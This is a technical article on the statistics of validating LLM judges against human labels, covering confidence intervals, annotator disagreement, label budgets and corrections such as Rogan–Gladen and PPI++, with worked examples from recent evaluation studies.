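Fisher's formula gives slightly too narrow an interval for rank correlations. A common adjustment widens the interval for Opus to 0.72–0.93. Either way, 40 transcripts are enough to rule out o4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B as judges with this prompt, and to show that Opus ranks transcripts much as the researchers do.

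The set can't validate Opus for any single behaviour. The 40 transcripts cover 12 behaviours, an average of just over three each, and Gupta and colleagues give no breakdown. If three were about sabotage, a judge could misplace all three by 25 ranks, order the rest correctly and still have a correlation of about 0.8.

Picking transcripts from across the score range also raises the correlation between judge and human scores. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human scores plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the correlation is 0.86. If most transcripts are harmless and the human scores have a standard deviation of only 1.2, the same judge's correlation is 0.58.

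### The best of 11 judges

The difference between Opus and Sonnet 4.5 may not be due to chance, even though their intervals overlap. Both judges scored the same transcripts, and their scores correlate at 0.85, so an unusual transcript affects both in much the same way. A test that accounts for this gives a p-value of about 0.03, or 0.05 with the adjustment for ranks. That would be modest evidence for Opus if the researchers had chosen these two judges in advance.

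Instead, Bloom tested 11 judges and highlighted the best, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.75. On 40 transcripts, the best would be expected to reach about 0.84 if their errors were independent, or about 0.81 if their errors overlapped as much as those of Opus and Sonnet 4.5. The inflation in Bloom is probably smaller, because several judges were never close to the top. With only three contenders at 0.75 and overlapping errors, the best would be expected to reach 0.78. Opus's 0.86 is therefore probably a few hundredths too high, but it is unlikely to be just luck.

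The remedy is to choose a judge on one set and measure it on another. Splitting 40 transcripts in half would leave only 20 for measurement, and a correlation of 0.86 on 20 transcripts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.94. Labelling 40 new transcripts to measure the chosen judge would be better.

The comparison also favours Claude because Gupta and colleagues had refined the prompt by correcting mistakes that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 made. They acknowledge that this probably helped both models. GPT-5 might do better with a prompt refined on its own mistakes.

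*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a set of the same size for a similar purpose, to choose among several LLM rater set-ups. Nineteen students rated answers to 40 mathematics questions, 16 items each, giving about 300 ratings. The extra ratings make the label for each question more reliable, but there are still only 40 questions, so an interval that treated the 300 ratings as independent would be too narrow.

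### Why correlation doesn't validate a pass mark

Bloom's headline rates depend on how many scores reach 7, which a rank correlation doesn't measure because it compares only the order of the scores. Suppose humans score five transcripts 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, giving a rate of 40%. A judge that scores every transcript two points higher than the humans would report 60%, and one that scores every transcript a point lower would report 20%, yet both would have a rank correlation of 1 with the human scores.

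Judges do differ in this way. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models score the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent sessions, also from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score more severely, and Claude Sonnet and Opus more conservatively.

Gupta and colleagues were aware of the problem and also grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus and the human scorers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one chose low and the other high. This is better evidence for the pass mark than the correlation is, but each group has few transcripts. If 13 of the 40 were in the high group and Opus classified them all correctly, its true error rate on such transcripts could still be as high as 21%.

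Leniency towards one developer's models is just as hard to detect. Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge in Bloom's published benchmarks, where recent Claude models have some of the lowest rates. If half of the 40 transcripts came from Claude models and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the set could reliably detect only a bias larger than about one point. A smaller bias could still move many borderline transcripts below 7.

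A separate test supports Bloom without relying on hand labels. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten unusual traits, hid those instructions from the judge and compared the results with those of uninstructed models. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from the uninstructed ones for nine traits. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much. The test shows that the whole tool can detect large differences in behaviour, but not whether 7 is the right cut-off for subtle cases.

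### Agreement, zero errors and rare cases

Agreement rates have similar margins. If a judge is right on 90 of 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%. (This uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus margin for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.)

A judge that makes no errors on 40 hand-labelled items could still be wrong about 7% of the time. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 40 items is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.072. Dividing three by the number of items gives a quick approximation of this error rate.

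A small labelled set is least precise about rare cases. If 5% of answers violate a policy, a random sample of 100 contains about five violations. If the judge catches four of five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity, the share of violations it catches, runs from 38% to 96%. The other 95 answers only help estimate how often it raises false alarms.

| Result on the hand-labelled set | 40 items | 100 items | 400 items |
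|---|---|---|---|
| 90% agreement: 95% interval | 77–96% | 83–94% | 87–93% |
| Rank correlation of 0.86: 95% interval | 0.75–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.83–0.88 |
| No errors: the true error rate could be as high as | 7% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 5% violations, all caught: true sensitivity could be as low as | 22% | 55% | 86% |

Kappa and Youden's J are even less precise. For the earlier confusion table of 100 answers, kappa is 0.51 (approximate interval 0.27 to 0.75) and J is 0.45 (0.23 to 0.67). The interval for J is wide mainly because the table has only 20 bad answers.

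High agreement can hide a failure to find rare cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares human and LLM checks of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. About 5.5% of the pairs are problem cases. A panel of LLM validators agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs but found only 11% of the problem cases. A validator that never flagged anything would agree on 94.5%. A single person agreed on 86.9% but found 47% of the problem cases.

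If 5% of answers contain violations, a team has to label about 1,000 random answers to find 50 violations. It can save effort by labelling more of the answers that look suspicious, provided it records how it chose them and weights the results accordingly. If it labels only answers that the judge flagged, it can't find violations that the judge missed.

*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity rules, illustrates what a larger set can do. Three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of phrasing the requests. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority label on 90.8% of the valid cases, with an interval of about 89% to 92%, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5%, so even 1,000 labels don't clearly separate the two judges. They do allow a separate check of each phrasing, although an agreement of 90% on 200 responses has an interval from 85% to 93%.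 Agreement was lowest when the request was covert.

### Errors in the labels

All of these intervals assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose the labels and the judge are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no items, they agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, it looks more accurate than it is. Labelling more items narrows the interval but doesn't remove either bias.

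In Bloom, the researchers who built the tool also scored the transcripts. They don't report how many people scored each one or how well those people agreed. If two people's scores had a correlation of 0.80, a judge that perfectly captured what they have in common would reach a correlation of only √0.80 ≈ 0.89 with one person's scores. Opus's 0.86 could therefore be close to the maximum, but there isn't enough published data to confirm this. The researchers know what the behaviour descriptions mean, which helps them label the transcripts. But they also wrote the judge's prompt, so a high correlation may partly reflect their own interpretation of borderline behaviour.

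An LLM judge can agree with people more than people agree with one another. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón et al., 2026) studied whether models give different advice to users with different Chilean names. LLM judges rated the answers from 1 to 5 for technical language and helpfulness. To check the judges, five annotators rated 198 answers from GPT-4o mini, with three ratings per answer.

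| Quality | Judge and the average of three people | Two individual people | Judge and one person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical language | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Helpfulness | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that the judges have an advantage because they are compared with an average, in which individual errors partly cancel out. This advantage can be estimated from the correlation r between two people's ratings, since the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For technical language, reliability rises from 0.31 for one person to 0.57 for three, so the judge's correlation with a single person would be about 0.557 × √(0.307/0.571) = 0.41.

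By this estimate, averaging explains a little over half of the gap. The judges may also apply the scale more consistently than a person does. Abeliuk and colleagues also repeated Bloom's selection problem by reporting, for each quality, the judge that correlated best with these same annotations. None of this shows that the judge recognises helpful answers better than a person does. The correlation between two people is only 0.15, so the annotators barely agree on what helpful means.

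Four of the five annotators were authors of the paper. The outside annotator agreed with the authors slightly more than the authors agreed with one another, so there is no sign that working together inflated their agreement. One outsider is too few to show whether other people would rate the answers the same way.

### Items with several defensible ratings

Some disagreements aren't errors. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a careful annotator may consider both ratings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Annotators usually have to pick one rating, which hides the indeterminacy.

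Suppose 40% of annotators label a comment toxic. Those annotators may be sure it is toxic while the other 60% are sure it isn't, or all of them may consider both ratings defensible and 40% happened to pick "toxic". A filter meant to remove anything that most people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell annotators what to do when several ratings apply.

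Allowing for several acceptable ratings, rather than forcing a single choice, can change which judge looks best. In the paper's toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the comparison allowed for several acceptable ratings, Mistral Small ranked first. In the final version of the paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, forced-choice validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one the paper's method selects.

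The human data behind this result are partly simulated. The datasets contained only forced-choice labels, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people who chose one rating would also have accepted the other. They based the range of these rates on the LLM judges, which they could prompt both to choose one rating and to select every acceptable one. The results show that the problem can be serious, but not how often it occurs with real human labels.

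The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie", with a clear instruction on when to use it. Otherwise, annotators can mark every rating they consider reasonable. A team that already has forced-choice labels can label a small subset both ways and use it to estimate the multiple-rating labels for the rest. In the experiments, 100 items labelled in both formats worked almost as well as complete data.

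### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree with one another, a fixed threshold such as 90% agreement makes little sense. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose asking whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
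2. Leave out one person. For each item, measure how closely the judge's label and that person's label match those of the remaining people.
3. Calculate how often the judge is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's rate, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the reduced rate.
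5. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge is at least as close as an expert on 80 of 100 items, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85. With ε = 0.2, the judge has to exceed 65% (85% minus ε), and it does (p = 0.006). With the same rates on 50 items, p is 0.04, and the judge would fail after the correction if all three comparisons gave that result. With ε = 0, it would fail even on 100 items, because it is slightly worse than the expert.

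The choice of ε often decides the outcome. In tests with four models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Even with ε at 0.2, none of the six judges passed on MT-Bench, the benchmark behind the standard argument for trusting LLM judges. This doesn't prove that the judges are bad, because the test has little power when annotators disagree a lot, and two experts agreed on only 66% of the MT-Bench items.

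Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of another annotator of the same kind, for the same labelling task and similar items. Unlike a rank correlation, the test penalises a judge whose scores are consistently too high. But it has no independent gold label, so it can't reveal mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. It also compares the judge with individual annotators, whose errors may cancel out when a study averages thousands of labels. A judge that is always slightly too lenient could pass, and its bias would remain in the average.

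Imbalanced labels also cause problems. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B passed the test on this criterion because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues consider this a merit of their measure, which captures how well the distributions match, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to find the inconsistent summaries. They also propose a version that gives rare labels more weight.

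### How many human labels to collect

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. A few dozen are enough to reject a judge whose rankings barely agree with human rankings, but measuring what share of rare violations a judge catches can take a thousand or more. To estimate a model's average score, a team can keep using the human labels alongside the judge's scores after validating the judge.

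Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for this case. The judge scores all N answers, people score a random subset of n, and the human scores correct the judge's average. Let n* be the number of human scores that would give the desired precision without a judge, and R² the squared correlation between human and judge scores. Solving Kim's equation for n gives

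n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

Suppose a team wants the precision of 200 human scores (n* = 200), which for a pass rate near 50% means a margin of about 7 percentage points. With R² = 0.7, it needs 65 human scores if the judge provides 2,000 scores, and about 93 if the judge provides 400. However many answers the judge scores, the number of human scores can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. A weak judge saves few human scores. At R² = 0.1 and n* = 100, the team needs 95 human scores with 200 judge scores and 92 with 400.

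If the judge is more accurate on some kinds of answers than on others, people should review more of the kinds it judges less accurately. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of the answers and 0.3 for the other half. The best allocation takes 33 human scores from the first half and 61 from the second, while a poor one needs 195 for the same precision. But the best allocation saves at most about 13% over simple random sampling in the cases Kim examined.

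The formula treats human scores as the truth and requires an estimate of R², which usually comes from a small pilot study and is uncertain with a pilot like Bloom's. A team might have 2,000 judge scores and want the precision of 200 human scores. If it treats Bloom's correlation of 0.86 as an ordinary correlation, it would need 57 human scores. It would need 34 if the correlation were 0.92, the top of the interval, and 93 if it were 0.75, the bottom. If the team collected 57 and the true correlation was 0.75, it would get the precision of only about 126 human scores. Kim therefore recommends planning with a deliberately low R², which is especially sensible when the judge was the best of several in the pilot.

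## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Kim's formula gives the number of human labels to collect, but a team still has to combine them with the judge's scores. Of the two main methods, the Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates and then reverses their effect on the pass rate. The other, prediction-powered inference, starts from the pass rate among the human-labelled answers and uses the judge's verdicts to make that estimate more precise. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction lets a team reuse labels from one model to correct another model's score, but corrections go most badly wrong when labels are reused this way.

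### Why a raw pass rate is biased

Let θ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. As explained at the start, the judge's overall pass rate is then

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0).

Suppose q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. A model with 50% correct answers gets a pass rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. A model with 20% correct answers gets 42%, and one with 90% gets 84%. The raw rate is right only when 75% of the answers are correct, because the wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers then balance. It is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones. Grading more answers makes the estimate of p more precise but doesn't correct this error.

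### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The denominator is Youden's J. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge above, a pass rate of 0.6 gives an estimate of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is the true share.

In practice, a team has to estimate q0 and q1 from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to LLM judges and give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. If the judge grades n answers and the calibration set has m0 incorrect and m1 correct ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

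[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J².

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. With a very large test set and 200 human labels, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the 95% margin in the example is about 0.09. With 40 labels it is about 0.20, so the team knows only that the true share is probably between 30% and 70%. (An adjustment that Lee and colleagues use for small samples widens this margin to about 0.22.)

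With 40 labels, the corrected score is also no more accurate than the raw score on average. The raw pass rate is 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 10 points. The correction is still useful because it gives an interval that shows this uncertainty, which the raw score does not.

Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with this judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. The interval contained the true value about 95% of the time whatever the model's accuracy, while an interval around the raw pass rate nearly always missed it. They also estimated the win rates of six models from Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the calibration set. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the margins were 9 to 13 points, too wide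 to separate closely matched models. The test and calibration votes came from the same collection, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the two differ.

An even split of the labels isn't always best. According to Lee and colleagues, the interval is shortest when

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q0) / (1 − q1)).

If the judge passes 84% of the answers, the rule assigns about 50 of 200 labels to incorrect answers and 150 to correct ones. This lowers the margin from about 9 points to 7.5. They suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates. But nobody knows which answers are correct until a person has graded them. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict would distort the error rates the team wants to measure, unless the team reweights the results.

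### When human labels alone are more precise

A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled answers that are correct. If those answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the margin of error is 7 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction has a margin of 9 points with the same number of labels and unlimited judge verdicts, so in this example it is less precise than using the labels alone.

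Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the calibration set is a large random sample, the correction has the lower variance only when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

At q = 0.9, this holds for models that get between 17% and 83% of answers correct. Below about q = 0.85, it never holds. So a judge that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer can't improve on the human labels through this formula, however many answers it grades.

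This comparison assumes that the team has labels for the model it is evaluating. If the team has labels only for other models, the Rogan–Gladen correction can still be useful, provided the judge's error rates are the same for the evaluated model and the others.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a general method for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions. Researchers have used it to estimate the share of spiral galaxies from images, for instance. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the version that most work on LLM judges now uses. For a pass rate, the estimate is

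human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

Suppose people mark 48% of 200 randomly chosen answers as correct. The judge passes 57% of the same 200 answers and 60% of the thousands of unlabelled ones. The 3-point gap suggests that the labelled answers were slightly worse than average, so the estimate should go up. With λ = 0.625, it rises by 0.625 × 3 ≈ 1.9 points, to 49.9%.

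The judge's general leniency has no effect here. If it passed an extra 10% of the answers in both groups, the difference would stay at 3 points. The method uses the judge only to detect whether the labelled sample is better or worse than the rest.

The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, the value that minimises the variance is

λ = Cov(human label, judge verdict) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge verdict)].

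If the judge's verdicts barely correlate with the human ones, the covariance and λ are both close to zero, and the estimate is almost the same as the human pass rate. The original version of PPI fixed λ at 1, so a poor judge could increase the variance. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 and a model with 50% correct answers, the variance at λ = 1 is 60% higher than with human labels alone. The best weight, 0.2, makes it 4% lower than with human labels alone.

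In simulations, Angelopoulos and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the predictions. PPI++ gave much the same intervals as the original method when there was little noise, and much the same intervals as the labelled data alone when there was a lot. At noise levels in between, it was better than both.

For the judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 and a model with 50% correct answers, the methods compare as follows. The figures assume an unlimited number of judge verdicts and use large-sample formulas:

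| Method | 95% margin with 40 labels | 95% margin with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, labels split evenly | 20 points | 9 points |
| Human labels alone | 15 points | 7 points |
| PPI++ | 12 points | 5 points |

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

With enough judge verdicts, PPI++ makes n human labels worth n / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts,

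ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth 320. This is the same relationship as in Kim's formula.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same kind of data. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the gold labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case, a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision, for example from 200 to 100.

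Dorner and colleagues present this as a limit on evaluating new models that may be better than their judge. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would match the gold labels exactly as often as the model is right, so the limit applies to judges that match them no more often than that. The algebra is the same when "pass" and "fail" are swapped, so the limit also applies to a test for rare violations if the judge matches the gold labels no more often than one that never flags anything.

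Two judges with the same agreement can therefore save different numbers of labels. Suppose a judge agrees with the gold labels on 90% of answers and wrongly passes as many as it wrongly fails. If the model being evaluated gets 60% of answers correct, each human label combined with the judge's scores is worth 2.7 labels used without the judge. If the model gets 90% correct, each is worth 1.2, because the judge wrongly passes half of the bad answers.

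The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts and human labels for a random sample of answers. There are several ways around the limit:

- Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, so that the judge is more accurate than the model.
- If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from two to four.
- Sampling separately within groups of answers can help, although in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels for strong models.

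The savings in the experiments were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU, where one model's answers served as the answer key for another, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by more than two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, this factor stayed below two for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

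Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement guarantees little about a raw score. At 90% agreement, a model's judged pass rate can be up to 10 points too high or too low. If one model's score is too high and another's too low, the judge could rank them in the wrong order whenever the true gap is less than 20 points. Ruling this out for models 2 points apart would take 99% agreement on both.

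Reversals are especially likely when the judge is weaker than all the models it grades. Dorner and colleagues took Claude's MMLU answers and corrected more and more of the mistakes to simulate a series of improving models. They then scored these models using GPT-4's answers as the key. A model loses a point when it corrects a mistake that GPT-4 also makes, and gains nothing if GPT-4 makes a different mistake on that question. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, on yes-or-no questions, a judge can completely reverse the ranking if every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge answers correctly.

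### Results with 15 to 30 labels

PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone when the labelled set is large, but with a few dozen labels the estimate of λ is noisy. The open-source Python package evalstats, described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), pulls λ towards a more stable value and includes the uncertainty about λ in the interval. The resulting estimate can lose some precision when the judge is very good.

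Arawjo tested corrected versions of nine common significance tests in simulations with many kinds of judge bias. When two groups did not really differ, the corrected tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as they should. Tests on raw judge scores often had much higher false positive rates. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly sampled human labels for each model or condition, and evalstats does not calculate a correction with fewer than 15.

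The benefit depends on ρ². In simulations with 1,000 judge-scored items, a ρ² of 0.4 made human labels worth about 1.5 times as much, and 0.6 made them worth about 2.3 times as much. At 0.2, the gain was as low as 6%. Arawjo therefore suggests aiming for at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and not using judges below 0.2. The judge in the confusion table at the start, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, has a ρ² of 0.27, so it would make 100 human labels worth up to 137.

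The number of judge scores matters too, as in Kim's formula. At ρ² = 0.4, 30 labels and 300 judge scores are about as informative as 47 labels alone, so someone who can easily label another 17 answers doesn't need the judge.

The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. On rating scales, the raw scores produced the most false findings when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 (on weighted kappa and a similar measure). This is probably because a small but consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

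In an example from Arawjo, six LLM judges scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human raters. The raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had scored essays on one topic too high by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and those on another too low by 0.06. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test wrongly found a significant difference 5% of the time.

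A second example uses artificial data and a judge that rewards length. A new prompt improves a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens it, so the judge's scores show no improvement. With 15 labels for each prompt, the corrected estimate of the improvement averaged 1.46 points over repeated draws. In about 37% of those draws, however, the verdict after correction was still no difference. Fifteen labels per prompt can therefore remove a bias on average but be too few for a reliable conclusion.

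These results can be invalid if a team doesn't choose the items to label at random, or if it uses the same labels both to improve the judge's prompt and to correct its scores. After such tuning, the judge fits the labelled items better than the rest, so the correction underestimates its errors. Errors can also be underestimated when the judge agrees with every label in a small set, because PPI then treats the judge as flawless. To address this, Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false pass and one imaginary false fail for each condition.

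### The premise for reusing labels

Measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for all models avoids the expense of labelling 30 or 100 answers for each new model. Lee and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid in this case if the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and not on which model wrote it, how long it is or what it is about. The share of correct answers may then differ between the calibration set and the new material.

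PPI doesn't have this advantage. Suppose 75% of the calibration answers are correct but only 50% of the new model's are, and the judge again has q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9. The judge passes 75% of the calibration answers, which is exactly the true share, so PPI with λ = 1 makes no correction and its estimate is the new model's raw pass rate of 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true share, 50%.

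Lee and colleagues consider the premise realistic because the judge and its prompt stay the same. But they also note that length and style can influence a judge, and the biases described in the earlier sections are influences of this kind.

Family preference breaks the premise because the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5's specificity was 0.62 on its own code and 0.98 on code from unrelated models. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.95 for all models, and it grades a related model with the same specificity as its own code. If 80% of that model's answers are correct, the raw pass rate is 83.6%. Correcting this with the error rates for unrelated models raises it to 87.7%, which more than doubles the error. The premise fails whether the lower specificity comes from favouritism or from bugs that are hard to spot.

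Format sensitivity makes this correction unreliable because the judge's error rates depend on presentation. When Moon and colleagues added the comment "correct code" to Python programs, GPT-4o passed 92% of the correct ones instead of 85%, and 49% of the incorrect ones instead of 37%. If two models each write correct programs 50% of the time but only one adds the comment, their raw pass rates are 61% without the comment and 70.5% with it. Correcting both with the error rates for plain code gives 50% and 70%, which widens the false gap from about 10 points to about 20.

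Even if a judge treats all models alike, its sensitivity can differ between the calibration set and a new agent, which makes the correction inaccurate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successes on short tasks and 75% on long ones, whichever agent did the work. If half of the successes in the calibration set are long, the judge's sensitivity on that set is 85%. For a new agent whose successes are 90% long, it is 77%. With a specificity of 0.9 and a true success rate of 60%, a correction that uses the 85% figure would give an estimate of about 54%. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge doesn't reliably help. Three votes would narrow a gap between 95% and 75% but widen one between 60% and 40%.

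Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates for different groups, such as short and long answers, and correcting each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a different estimator that can also handle such groups. Correcting by group would work well for the code comment, since a program can easily find it. But the team has to know which features matter and have enough labels for each group. Using PPI++ with human labels for a random sample of the new model's answers avoids this problem, because comparing those labels with the judge's scores captures whatever biases the judge has towards that model.

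### A correction that makes the wrong model win

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the reuse of labels on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the gold labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged whether each model's reasoning, shown without its final answer, led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set and the rest as the test set.

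In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 0.048 for Gemma. The estimates of this lead, with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
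| Rogan–Gladen, own labels for each model | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) |
| PPI++, own labels, same total number | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |
| PPI++, own labels, twice as many | 0.142 (0.090 to 0.195) | 0.133 (0.082 to 0.185) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction makes the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The corrected intervals are far from the true value, so a reader would confidently conclude that Qwen is much better.

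The judges treated the two models differently. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 showed nearly the same difference as a judge, although it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. Some of these rejections may not be mistakes, because the judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the gold label only records whether the final answer was right. A model that reaches the right answer with poor reasoning would lower the judge's measured sensitivity.

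### How a small J magnifies the error

If a judge has the same error rates for two models, the raw gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J, so a shared correction divides the raw gap by J. Mistral Large's J for Qwen's answers was 0.382, so a raw gap of −0.127 becomes about −0.33. As long as J is positive, this correction can't change which model ranks higher. If the judge has ranked them wrongly, the correction makes the false gap larger.

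PPI++ can't avoid this with reused labels either. Fiedler shows that λ would then have to equal 1/J for the estimate to be unbiased, and with that weight PPI++ turns into the Rogan–Gladen formula. For one model corrected with another's error rates, the bias is

[θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0] / J,

where Δq1 and Δq0 are the differences in sensitivity and specificity between the two models, and J comes from the model with the labels. At J = 0.5, the correction doubles the effect of any such difference. At J = 0.2, it multiplies the effect by five.

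Using separate labels for each model removes this bias but not the instability. Mistral Large's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.094, with an interval that includes zero. The correction divides by J, and dividing by a number that could be zero can give almost any result, so the interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0 to 100%.

### Warning signs and the maths case

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, ΔJ, before trusting a corrected comparison. Both figures were clear reasons for caution in biology, where, with Mistral Large as the judge, J was close to zero for Gemma and ΔJ was −0.289 (interval −0.456 to −0.125). However, calculating ΔJ requires labels for both models, so sharing labels between them saves less labelling.

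The maths questions show that these figures can look acceptable when the comparison is wrong. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a lead of 0.003 for Gemma. Mistral Large's J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero (−0.253 to 0.016). Gemma 4 was better still, with a J of 0.642 and 0.671. Yet all four of the raw and shared estimates put Qwen ahead, with intervals that exclude a tie:

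| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) |
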